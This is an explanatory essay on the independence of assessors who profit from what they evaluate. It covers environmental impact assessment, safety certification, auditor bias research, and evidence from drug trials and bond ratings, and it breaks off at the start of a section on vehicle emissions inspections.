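# Independence of assessors when those who approve or evaluate a project profit from it

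## What does it mean for an assessor to be independent?

Before a company may build a large dam or sell a new aircraft, most governments want someone to examine what could go wrong. An assessor is the person or body that examines and reports on the effects or safety of a project or system. Roughly, an assessor is independent when nobody who gains from a particular answer can influence it. Many assessors don't meet this standard. The company that wants the project often pays for the study, and some approving authorities (the bodies that decide whether a project may go ahead) own part of the projects they consider.

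Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is the legally required study of a project's environmental effects before approval. The United States gave it a legal basis in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and more than 180 countries now use it. EIA law requires the approving authority to find out what the project will do, hear objections and give reasons, but it does not usually require any particular environmental result. Once the authority has taken these steps, EIA law usually lets it approve a harmful project. Any protection an EIA gives therefore depends heavily on the quality of its information, and so on the people who supply it.

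### The stages of an EIA

The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) is a convenient model because it specifies who does most of the tasks. Under the directive, the project developer is whoever wants to build, whether a company or a public authority. Suppose an invented company, Arle Hydro, wants to dam a valley and hold back 8 million cubic metres of water.

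Screening comes first and determines whether the project needs a full assessment. Oil refineries, motorways and dams that store more than 10 million cubic metres always do. For a smaller dam, the approving authority examines the individual case, applies a threshold set by the member state, or does both. Arle Hydro describes the dam and its likely effects, and may add measures it hopes will avoid harm. The authority decides largely on that information, normally within 90 days, and publishes its reasons. No one from outside the company has to visit the valley before this decision, and if the authority finds no likely significant effect, no impact study is done.

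Scoping determines what the study has to cover. Arle Hydro can ask the authority for an opinion on this, and a member state can make such opinions compulsory. The authority consults environmental and local bodies before giving its opinion, which the study must then follow. If the company doesn't request an opinion and national law doesn't require one, the company decides what the study covers, subject to a minimum list of contents.

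The project developer is responsible for the impact study, which covers the dam, its likely significant effects, the measures against them and only those reasonable alternatives that the developer has itself studied. The developer must ensure that "competent experts" prepare the study. No article of the directive specifies who pays these experts, but in practice Arle Hydro would hire and pay a consultancy.

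The authority reviews the study and must have, or have access to, enough expertise to do so. It can demand more information from Arle Hydro and, where appropriate, carry out its own examination. Environmental bodies comment on the study, and the public has at least 30 days to comment too. Taxes or application fees normally cover the authority's time, while objectors who want their own expert generally have to pay for one themselves.

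When it decides, the authority writes a reasoned conclusion on the dam's significant effects and includes it in a consent, usually with conditions, or refuses and explains why. If the dam is approved, Arle Hydro must carry out the protective measures, and the member state decides how to monitor for serious harm, in proportion to the size of the project. The directive does not specify who takes the measurements or pays for them, but it is often the operator.

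The authority makes every formal decision in this chain, but it gets most of its facts from Arle Hydro. That reliance may grow. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation to speed up assessments. Changes or extensions to existing projects would go through screening only, unless they involved major works with risks similar to or greater than the original's, according to the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*. In November 2026 the Parliament adopted its own position, which would cap assessments at 300 days, with up to 60 more in exceptional cases, as dpa-AFX reported in *EU-Parlament befürwortet Lockerung von Umweltvorgaben*. Projects in some favoured sectors may also gain tacit approval when an authority misses its deadline, according to The Irish Times' *New EU law to speed up construction of data centres*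 (2026). If that provision survives, a project could go ahead before the authority had finished checking its study. None of this is law yet. The European Environmental Bureau, which campaigns against the plan, expects a provisional agreement with the member states in early 2027, according to its statement *Weber's EPP continues its crusade against nature, with the far right's help* (2026).

### Safety evaluation

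The safety of a machine or structure is assessed through a similar chain, though the steps have other names. The manufacturer or operator runs tests. Its engineers then write a safety argument (many industries call it a safety case), which uses the test results as evidence that the machine or structure is safe enough for a stated use. A certifier, which may be a public agency or a private firm, checks the argument and issues a certificate. A regulator sets the standard and can withdraw permission. For Arle Hydro's dam, the tests would cover the rock and the concrete, the argument would be that the spillway can pass a flood of a given size, and the certifier might be a dam engineer from outside the design team. The applicant pays for the tests and the argument, and commonly for the certifier too. Regulators are funded by taxes, by fees from the firms they supervise, or by both.

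Unlike most EIAs, certification normally has a pass mark, so an assessor who favours the client can help by finding that the product meets it. In an EIA, the same bias can affect less clear-cut judgements, such as whether a loss of spawning ground is "not significant".

### Conflict of interest, corruption and error

Someone with a duty to judge impartially has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain from one answer, whether or not that prospect affects their judgement. If the gain is money that depends on the outcome (fees, future contracts, shares, dividends, royalties, revenue), the person or body has a financial stake.

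Medicine has produced one of the more careful accounts of conflicts of interest. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* describes a conflict as circumstances in which a secondary interest may unduly influence judgements about a primary one. For a medical researcher, the primary interest is sound research. For Arle Hydro's consultant, it would be a true account of what the dam will do to the river. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most of them are legitimate. Conflict rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, though the paper does not claim that money corrupts more than ambition does.

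A conflict of interest is a situation, so a person can have one without doing anything corrupt. The OECD (2003), an organisation of mostly wealthy states, makes this distinction in its guidelines for public officials. Once a private interest has actually compromised an official's work, it prefers the terms misconduct, abuse of office or, in some cases, corruption. The distinction matters in practice because kickbacks and scientific fraud call for investigation and punishment, whereas conflict rules, in the National Academies' view, work best when they prevent or correct harm.

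A lack of independence is also different from error. A consultant with no stake in a project can underestimate how many fish will die in the turbines because the survey was short or the model was poor, while one who depends on Arle Hydro for next year's income can get the number right. One wrong forecast is therefore weak evidence that an assessor lacks independence. A long run of wrong forecasts that all favour the client is better evidence, but not proof, because biases that have nothing to do with money can also favour one side. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) lists several biases, including overconfidence, groupthink and giving more weight to whatever confirms an existing belief, and engineers who have spent their careers on dams might well have all of these.

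The National Academies committee gave several answers to the objection that people should judge the work and ignore the assessor's financial interests. Outsiders can rarely establish motive, since a study contains many small choices, and a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Most people affected by a professional judgement cannot check it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage has occurred. Many judgements are also close calls, with respectable reasons on either side, so whether people accept them depends on whether they can trust whoever made them. The committee was writing about doctors, but its answers seem to apply at least as well to dams, where a forecast about fish can be tested only by counting the fish after the valley has been flooded.

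### Independence in fact, in appearance, and in control of the work

Auditors have had to define independence in more detail than most professions, because investors rely on accounts that the audited company pays someone to check. IESBA requires auditors to be independent both in mind and in appearance. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means that the auditor reaches a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that the auditor avoids circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. The third party need not be an accountant, but knows all the relevant facts that the auditor knows or could reasonably be expected to know. Such a person would very likely reach that conclusion if Arle Hydro's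 consultant owned a block of the company's shares, but not on the basis of village rumour.

An assessor can have independence of mind without independence in appearance, or the reverse. A shareholder in the company may be scrupulous, and a consultant with no ties to it may favour hydropower so strongly that no survey finding would concern him. Nobody can inspect a state of mind, so rules can only address an assessor's circumstances. A rule on independence is therefore nearly always about appearance in the auditors' sense.

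The OECD and the National Academies committee disagree somewhat about how far to take this. The OECD separates actual conflicts from apparent ones, in which a private interest seems able to improperly influence an official but is not, and from potential ones, which would become actual if the official took on a particular task. The National Academies committee disliked the contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts. It feared that people would consider a conflict real only once someone had given in to it, and that loose talk of perceptions would expose proper conduct to unfair charges. The first worry does not really apply to the OECD's definition, which requires only that an interest could improperly influence the official. The second seems fair, and the informed third party test is a reasonable answer to it.

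Money is also not the only thing that can compromise an assessor. IESBA sorts the dangers into five threats, and Arle Hydro's consultancy could meet every one of them:

- self-interest, if it hopes for the company's next contract;
- self-review, if it has to judge a river survey that its own staff made two years earlier;
- advocacy, if it argues the company's case at the public hearing;
- familiarity, if this is their tenth project together;
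- intimidation, if the company hints that it will withhold payment.

Under the code, an accountant facing too great a threat must remove its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline the work. In some situations, the code treats declining the work as the only adequate response.

Financial independence is also different from control over the work. An assessor paid with public money can still depend on the project developer for the method (which questions, which seasons, which baseline), for access (to the site, the design files, the staff) and for publication. Suppose a public fund pays for the fish survey, but Arle Hydro allows visits only in August and holds a redaction right, meaning that it can have information removed from the report before publication. The surveyors then have very little independence, even though they have no financial stake. In other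 cases, a developer pays for the assessment, but the contract lets the assessor choose the method and guarantees publication. The National Academies committee similarly said that a company's research contract with a university generally carries less risk if the university has checked its terms on data access, sponsor review and publication rights.

By this measure, the European Union rules are uneven. They are fairly strong on publication, since the authority must make the study available to the public concerned, subject to commercial confidentiality. They also give the authority some say over method, through scoping. The rules on access mostly help the developer. Authorities must share any relevant information they hold with the developer, but no article gives an outside expert a right to enter the site.

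### Three positions of the stake

A financial stake can enter the process at different points, and where it enters matters a good deal. The same dam can illustrate three of these points.

In the first arrangement, the project developer pays the assessor. Arle Hydro hires a consultancy for €400,000 to write the impact study. That fee is minor for a large engineering group but is a fifth of the year's income for a firm with a turnover of €2 million. The National Academies committee advised measuring a secondary interest relative to the recipient's income in this way. It also listed two other signs of likely influence, which are how long and close the relationship is and how much discretion the professional has. A consultancy has plenty of discretion, since it may choose which months to count fish, how many years of river flow to include and what loss to call significant. Still, someone without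 a stake reads the study, and a competent authority with nothing to gain can send it back.

An approving authority may own part of the project, as when the regional government holds 30% of Arle Hydro and one of its departments decides whether to consent to the company's dam. If the dam earns €10 million a year and the company pays all of it out, a refusal costs the region €3 million a year for as long as the dam would have run. The OECD definition concerns the private interests of public officials, so it does not fit this case well, since no official has to gain personally. Recusal (the withdrawal of a conflicted person from a decision) does not remove the conflict either, because the region keeps its stake whoever decides.

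The region's dividends from the dam look like a secondary interest even if they pay for schools, because its duty as an approving authority is to examine the dam's effects objectively. The region could argue, with some justification, that funding schools is also a public duty and so it has no improper interest. The National Academies committee put "conflicts of obligation", in which two duties collide and neither clearly comes first, in a separate category. EU law recognises a conflict of interest at least where the authority is also the developer, and requires some separation of functions in that case.

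In the remaining arrangement, the developer assesses and approves its own project. The region drops Arle Hydro and builds the dam through its own water agency. The agency's engineers write the study, and its board reads the study and grants the consent. This combines self-assessment, in which a body assesses its own project, with self-approval. AI developers (companies that train and release AI models) do something similar when they test a model and then decide whether to release it. Self-interest and self-review are now both present. The National Academies committee counted a conflict as more serious where accountability is weaker. It also held that independent review helps only if the reviewers have no conflicts of their own, a condition that no reviewer inside the agency meets.

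Real projects can combine these arrangements. A region that owns 30% of Arle Hydro may be reviewing a study by a consultancy that Arle Hydro pays, so both the consultancy and the region have a stake. In the EU, the remaining check comes from outsiders. Environmental bodies and the public can comment before the decision, and members of the public with a sufficient interest, including environmental organisations, can ask a court or another independent body to review both the substance and the procedure of the decision for legality.

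## How does money change what an assessor finds?

A consultancy that depends on Arle Hydro may write a favourable report because its staff decided to lie, but it can also write one in good faith. Arle Hydro may have hired it because its honest estimates tend to come out low, or the staff may read doubtful evidence in the client's favour and believe what they write. Sometimes the staff report accurately on everything they saw, but Arle Hydro chose what to show them. These differences affect which remedies work, since the threat of a fine mainly deters people who know they are doing something wrong.

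### Deliberate leniency

Suppose an assessor knows that the truthful report would be adverse and is thinking of writing a favourable one instead. Let V be the value of future business from the client. The client might leave in any case, but an adverse report raises the chance of losing it by d, so honesty costs the assessor d × V on average. The false report carries a different risk. With probability p someone detects it, and the assessor then loses L in fines, damages and other work. For an assessor who cares only about money, the false report pays when

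d × V > p × L

In a hypothetical example, V is €100,000, d is 0.5, p is 0.02 and L is €500,000. An honest report costs the assessor €50,000 in expected business, while a false one costs €10,000 in expected penalties. Although the penalty is five times the value of the client, the false report leaves the assessor €40,000 better off on average, because the client is far more likely to react to an adverse report than anyone is to detect a false one. With the other numbers unchanged, honesty would be more profitable only if p rose above 10%, L rose above €2.5 million or d fell below 0.1. Some reforms aim to lower d by taking the choice of assessor away from the client, and others aim to raise p by having someone else repeat the measurements.

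Financial auditing gives some idea of these terms in practice. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite evidence that clients are more likely to switch auditors after a critical report, so d is above zero. V can be much larger than the fee for the report itself. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, and some firms discounted audits to start relationships that might become profitable later. The article lists studies on both sides of whether large consulting fees bias audits. Penalties come late, if at all, and a 1995 US law made them smaller by limiting each defendant in a securities fraud case to its own share of the liability.

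The inequality leaves out conscience, which presumably keeps many assessors honest even when they would profit from lying. It also leaves out attitudes to risk, which may make lying more likely. Moore and colleagues note that people who must choose between a certain loss and a gamble on a larger one tend to gamble. An auditor who reports against a client faces an almost certain loss.

### Selection without dishonesty

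A developer can also get a false result from honest assessors. In another constructed example, a factory's true pollution is 110 and the legal limit is 100. Assessors measure it with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of their readings fall between 90 and 130. The factory passes if the reading is 100 or lower. That limit is half a standard deviation below the true level, so a single assessor will report a pass 31% of the time.

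Suppose the factory hires five assessors, whose errors are independent, and submits only the lowest reading. The probability that all five report a failure is 0.69 to the fifth power, or about 16%, so the factory has a passing report to submit 84% of the time. The lowest of the five readings averages about 87, well inside the limit. If the factory instead had to submit the average of all five, it would wrongly pass only about 13% of the time. Five honest measurements can therefore inform the regulator better than one would, or much worse, depending on whether the factory chooses which to submit.

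A project developer rarely has to pay for five studies to get this benefit. Consultancies use different models and different ideas of what counts as a significant loss, so some will consistently produce lower estimates. A developer can identify these consultancies from past reports. If enough developers do this, the consultancies with higher estimates lose work and may leave the market, even though nobody has asked anyone to change a number. Selection depends on assessors disagreeing, so if all five used the same method and made the same error, the factory would gain nothing from the extra four. Developers probably have more room to select in an EIA, where the key judgements are loose, than in a test with a fixed protocol.

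The finding that clients leave auditors after critical reports fits two explanations equally well. Clients may be punishing auditors for honest criticism, which could encourage deliberate leniency, or they may be looking for auditors who honestly take a more favorable view. An investigator who checked each auditor for dishonesty would miss the second process.

### Self-serving judgement

The evidence that people bias their judgement without knowing it comes largely from a series of experiments by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes one in which 98 business students read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Half played the injured plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and half played the defendant. Each student predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading the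 same file, and accurate predictions earned a reward. Each pair of plaintiff and defendant then tried to settle, paying legal fees for every five minutes of delay.

The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs that received no further instruction, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The researchers asked the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting. In those pairs the average gap was $4,676, and 4% failed to settle. In the team's earlier work, telling people about the bias did not help. They expected it in their opponent but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

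Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe an earlier experiment that tested this by changing when participants learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they read the file, and others after they had read it and made their predictions. The researchers expected people to process new information in a biased way more easily than they would revise an unbiased estimate they had already made. Babcock and colleagues took the results as evidence that the bias causes failed negotiations and does not merely accompany them. If the bias enters while people read the file, a consultant who knows the client from the first day of a project is in the worse position, that of the participants who learned their side first.

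Litigants openly want to win, though, whereas an assessor is supposed to be impartial. Later experiments came closer to the assessor's position. In *Extension* (Spamann 2020), law students randomly assigned to argue one side of a case overestimated that side's chances within 40 minutes, and reminding them that prediction needs a more neutral view did not reduce the bias. More time does not seem to remove it either. Spamann (2024) cites a study of a moot court competition in which students were still biased after a median of more than 30 hours' work. In *Role‐Induced Bias in Court*, people who had played prosecutors and defence counsel in an experiment remained biased after they stopped playing the role, even with a substantial payment for accuracy.

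Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five problems on which the accounting rules were unclear. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The eight-point difference is modest and only just statistically significant. But a real client might well have more influence. The experiment involved no real client or money, and the auditors had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form mentioned bias and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that shut down after auditing the energy company Enron.

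Their next experiment complicates the idea that money is the cause. Participants acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, which a panel of experts had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave a private estimate that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to the panel's. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the panel's.

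Some agents received a fixed fee, some shared in the client's gains and some hoped for future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates, which favoured the client even when agents were on a fixed fee. But the type of pay did change what agents told their clients. Only 17% of those hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation without comment, compared with about half of the others, and when they suggested a revision, it was usually to a more extreme figure.

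The researchers concluded that being answerable to one side biased private beliefs more than the money did. That seems right, and it suggests that a fixed fee would not make Arle Hydro's consultant neutral. But the experiment involved only 56 agents, with a few dollars at stake for each. It cannot rule out that a client who provides a fifth of a firm's income has more influence than one who provides a fiftieth.

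*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) uses this kind of evidence to argue that even honest and careful auditors can distort a company's accounts without meaning to. Accounting leaves a lot to judgement, and companies hire, pay and sometimes fire their own auditors, as *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* pointed out in MIT Sloan Management Review. Moore and colleagues (2006) call the gradual version of this distortion "moral seduction". In the first year an auditor lets through a practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would call the earlier decision into question. In the third year the auditor approves a clear breach, hoping the client will correct it before the next audit, and by the fourth the two are hiding it together.

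On this view, higher penalties are a weak remedy, because an auditor who believes the accounts are fair does not expect to be punished. In hearings before the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000, the profession's defenders said there was no evidence that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues answered that proving it in one case is nearly as hard as proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer, and that unconscious bias leaves no written evidence. Their answer is fair, but it also means that individual cases can hardly refute the theory, so the argument must rest on experiments and on comparisons across many audits. Another critic, Nelson, wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater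 risk.

The theory's own proponents found little support for one part of it, the idea that people are readier to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Such a tendency would be a worry for any authority that reviews a developer's study. In the experiment with auditors, it made no significant difference whether they worked out their own figure before or after judging the company's.

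### Control of scope, data and publication

A project developer that controls the inputs to a study can get a favourable result even from an unbiased assessor. Suppose Arle Hydro gives its consultancy river records from ten unusually wet years. The consultancy may calculate the lowest summer flow correctly from these records and still greatly overestimate how much water will remain below the dam in a dry year. A reviewer who repeats the calculation will get the same answer, and will find the problem only by asking for records from other years.

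Financial auditors have a partial remedy when they cannot examine everything that matters. They can issue a qualified opinion to tell readers that the audit was materially limited in scope. Readers of an environmental study need the same kind of statement about which data the consultancy asked for and did not get.

A company that controls publication may need only one assessor to get the same effect as in the selection example. If the factory can order five measurements from the same consultancy and release only the lowest, it will again have a pass to show 84% of the time, provided the errors vary from one measurement to the next. A right to redact can have a similar effect within a single report if the company removes the adverse results.

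An assessor's own organisation can also control the findings, and can publish a wrong conclusion even when some of its staff reached the right one. Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards of accuracy and independence. Moore and colleagues recount that the firm's most senior people overruled the group's recommendations about the Enron account.

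### When reputation disciplines assessors

The main argument for optimism is that clients pay assessors for their credibility, so assessors have good reason to protect it. The best-known version of this argument is in DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). An auditor who already knows a client's books can earn more from that client than a newcomer would at first, and the auditor's fear of losing that income gives the client some leverage. But an auditor caught cheating for one client may lose the others too. A firm with many clients therefore has more to lose, and DeAngelo concluded that larger firms should be more independent.

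Each additional client raises L in the inequality. Suppose that every other client in the constructed example is also worth €100,000, and that half of them would leave if the false report came to light. With ten other clients, L rises to €1 million and the expected penalty to €20,000, so lying is still profitable. With a hundred, L is €5.5 million and the expected penalty is €110,000, which is more than the €50,000 at stake with the client. The expected penalty equals that €50,000 when there are 40 other clients.

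Some evidence supports the argument. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how auditors treat larger clients among companies that might be in financial distress. Auditors were more likely to issue a formal warning about a company's survival when it was a larger client, the opposite of what dependence on fees alone would predict. The study attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations, and an auditor may well expect more attention if a large client collapses. According to Moore and colleagues, research is inconclusive on whether large audit firms resist pressure better than small ones. They add that a partner's career can depend on one account even when the firm's survival does not. Much of V is then personal to that partner, who shares the damage from a scandal with colleagues.

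Reputation also restrains an assessor only when the people who rely on the assessor's reports can recognise errors and want accuracy. Companies that need outside investors have some reason to prefer a trusted auditor, because investors may discount accounts they don't believe. A project developer mostly wants consent. If the approving authority gives every consultancy's report the same weight, a consultancy known to be lenient might even get more work. The argument holds for environmental assessors only if clients, the authority or the public can compare the forecast with what happened, trace an error to its author and treat that author's next report with more suspicion. If nobody counts the fish after the valley floods, p is close to zero and even a very valuable reputation gives little protection.

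Errors in accounts are easier to observe, since a company that has overstated its profits may eventually run out of money. Even so, discovery can be slow. Waste Management, another Andersen client, overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. Andersen had built its name on integrity, but over the years its ethics watchdogs lost influence to its salesmen, according to Moore and Loewenstein (2004). When Enron's accounts were exposed as false, Andersen lost its reputation and its business, much as DeAngelo's argument would predict, but the risk of this had not stopped the firm from approving the accounts.

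## How large is the effect where it has been measured?

To measure how a financial stake affects an assessor's findings, researchers need to compare similar cases judged with and without that stake. This is seldom possible in EIA, because developers commission most impact studies and there are few independent ones for comparison. The best estimates therefore come from other fields. In medicine, manufacturers pay for some studies and not for others, and in bond rating the source of payment changed on a known date.

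### Environmental impact assessment

Much of what researchers know about improper influence on EIAs comes from interviews and individual cases. *Deciding over nature* (Williams and Dupuy, 2016), a report for the Chr. Michelsen Institute in Norway, reviews the little research available on corruption in EIA and adds 16 interviews in Albania. It describes risks at four stages. At screening, a developer can bribe an official to rule that its project needs no assessment. During scoping, it can pay the experts to ignore an awkward effect. While the report is being prepared, the experts can invent or distort data, and the developer can buy the consent of local people. At submission and review, the developer can pay officials for approval. In the first three stages, the experts may also have a conflict of interest because the developer hired them, even if nobody offers a bribe.

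Some of the cases they collected show how the pressure works. In Guatemala, mining companies pay a consultant's costs in advance but withhold the wages until the report is complete, and then often pay them late or not at all. In Peru, mining company staff reportedly took flash drives into the ministry and helped officials edit impact studies. In India, the committees that review studies rarely or never make the required site visits, and some studies have contained text and data copied from reports on different projects.

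Albania has thousands of licensed private experts. Before 2015 they needed only a relevant diploma, a CV and a fee of about $75 to get a licence. The environment ministry can revoke the licence of anyone who submits three poor studies in a row, but reportedly it seldom or never does. One study listed a bird species that could not have been present at the site. The authorities approve around 70% of proposed projects, and Williams and Dupuy take this and the lack of sanctions as a sign of weak oversight. The lack of sanctions does seem to support their view, but the approval rate is much weaker evidence, since an authority that made developers improve bad projects before approving them would also have a high rate.

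The interviewees also blamed poor studies on a lack of expertise, underdeveloped methods and too few officials to check the drafts. Any of these could produce a bad report without a bribe or a conflict of interest. Williams and Dupuy acknowledge that empirical evidence of bribery and collusion is hard to find, and their study can't be used to estimate how often either occurs.

*Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined 68 recent impact statements from British Columbia, California, Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. The median statement reported two significant effects of the project itself and no significant cumulative effects (those that build up in combination with other projects).

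In 19% of the statements, the assessors judged significance both before and after taking the developer's protective measures into account. They identified 447 significant effects for which the developer proposed a measure, and decided that 425 (95%) would no longer be significant once the measure was in place. Singh and colleagues found no statement that assessed both how well the measures would work and how uncertain that was. Some measures were qualified by phrases such as "where feasible", which left it unclear whether the developer would carry them out.

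The researchers also looked at nine mines that risked leaking acid into nearby water. Such leaks can last for decades or centuries after a mine closes, but eight of the nine statements covered only the short term, and most covered no more than four years after closure.

All of these patterns favour the developer, as one would expect if its money influenced the assessors. But Singh and colleagues point out that few significant effects may remain because the process works and the worst projects never reach a statement. The researchers compared the statements with published science and did not measure what happened at the sites, so the protective measures might also work as well as the assessors assumed. Most importantly, they did not compare statements by who had paid for them. Public agencies with no stake might write equally optimistic statements out of habit or for lack of data.

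The study is better evidence of how much discretion assessors have. Every statement relied on professional judgement for most or all of its decisions about significance, and 69% did not clearly explain the criteria. Neither study provides a causal estimate of how often assessors use that discretion to favour whoever pays them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat varied who paid, but it studied auditors of factory pollution.

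### Drug and device trials

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review, by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It reports risk ratios, which here are the share of industry-sponsored studies with a favourable outcome divided by the share among the other studies. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

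The ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) for results on whether the product worked and 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) for the researchers' overall conclusions. If 60 of every 100 studies with other sponsors favoured the product, these ratios would imply about 76 favourable results and 80 favourable conclusions per 100 industry-sponsored studies. The review rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers had data on reported harms, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to support much of a conclusion.

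The difference did not seem to come from careless methods. Industry-sponsored studies did no worse than others at allocating patients to treatments, following them up or selecting outcomes to report, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checklists for bias miss something. A company might, for instance, compare its drug with a weak alternative but run the trial impeccably. A checklist that covers only the conduct of the trial would miss this, much as repeating the calculation would miss Arle Hydro's choice of wet-year river records.

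Lundh and colleagues say that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which seems somewhat stronger than their evidence allows, because nobody assigned the sponsors at random. Companies may pay mainly for trials of products they already expect to succeed, while public funders take on more doubtful questions, and this alone could push the ratio above 1. The review also found that the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed with their results less often (a ratio of 0.83). The choice of trials would less easily explain this finding, which suggests that at least part of the bias enters when people interpret the data.

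More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The first share is about 1.15 times the second. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9, which compares odds rather than shares. All of these trials had some industry money, so the comparison can't show what would happen without any. *Standalone interspinous process devices for lumbar spinal stenosis*, a review of a type of spinal implant, cites a study of 100 randomised trials in leading orthopaedic journals. About 85% of the industry-funded trials favoured the treatment, a significantly higher share than among the rest.

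Some medical studies seem to contradict Cochrane's finding, but at least one of them had too few trials to do so. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between the funder and the conclusion in 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients. Conclusions were positive in 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80%) and 7 of the 11 trials with other funding (64%). The ratio between those shares is 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's figure for results, but with only 11 trials in one group, the study had little chance of detecting an effect of that size.

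*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviews animal experiments on whether statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, protect against clogged arteries. It found a larger estimated benefit in the studies without industry money, which is harder to reconcile with a simple account of bias. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials needs an accurate answer, because it would lose money on a false success. Even so, the written conclusions favoured the drug more often in studies with some industry sponsorship (18 of 19, or 95%) than in those without it (21 of 28, or 75%), though chance could just about explain that difference.

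### Bond ratings

A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a borrower with a higher grade can usually pay less interest. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. A change in the economy or in a borrower's finances should have affected both ratings.

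While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. In their 2011 summary of the study, which covered bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, Jiang, Stanford and Xie put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise lowered the yield investors demanded by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year in interest in 1974.

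This is probably the cleanest test here of a change in who pays, although it covers only one agency and one date. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds on which it could expect higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit and therefore more reason to want a better grade. S&P could have changed its methods in 1974 for some other reason, but that reason would also have to explain this pattern.

Higher ratings may still be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and argues that companies shared more private information with agencies once they were paying them. After an agency began charging issuers, its default predictions became more accurate and more timely relative to those of an agency that charged investors. The more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. On this reading, S&P had been too pessimistic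 before it charged issuers because it had too little information.

Ratings rose in both studies, but the studies reach different conclusions about whether the rise was a mistake. Both could be partly right, since an agency might become more accurate on average while doing favours for its most valuable clients. The same trade-off could arise in an EIA. Arle Hydro's own consultant might see design files that an outsider would never get, and use them to write a better report or a more flattering one. Bond researchers can check ratings against later defaults, but researchers who study EIAs often have no comparable record of what happened afterwards.

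An assessor's owners can also have a stake in what it assesses. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied the decade after Moody's sold shares to the public. Two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's and owned stakes in companies whose bonds it rated. Moody's rated those bonds more favourably, relative to S&P, than the companies' characteristics could explain. The difference was greater where the two investors had larger or longer-held stakes. Kedia and colleagues found that it was not explained by Moody's knowing more about these companies. This kind of influence requires no extra fee, and a regulator might go easier on a government-owned plant for a similar reason.

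### Vehicle inspections

Vehicle inspections provide far larger samples. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price of the test, so garages can't attract customers by charging less for it, but they can by passing their cars. Each test brings in about $11 to $27, while a customer who returns for servicing and repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

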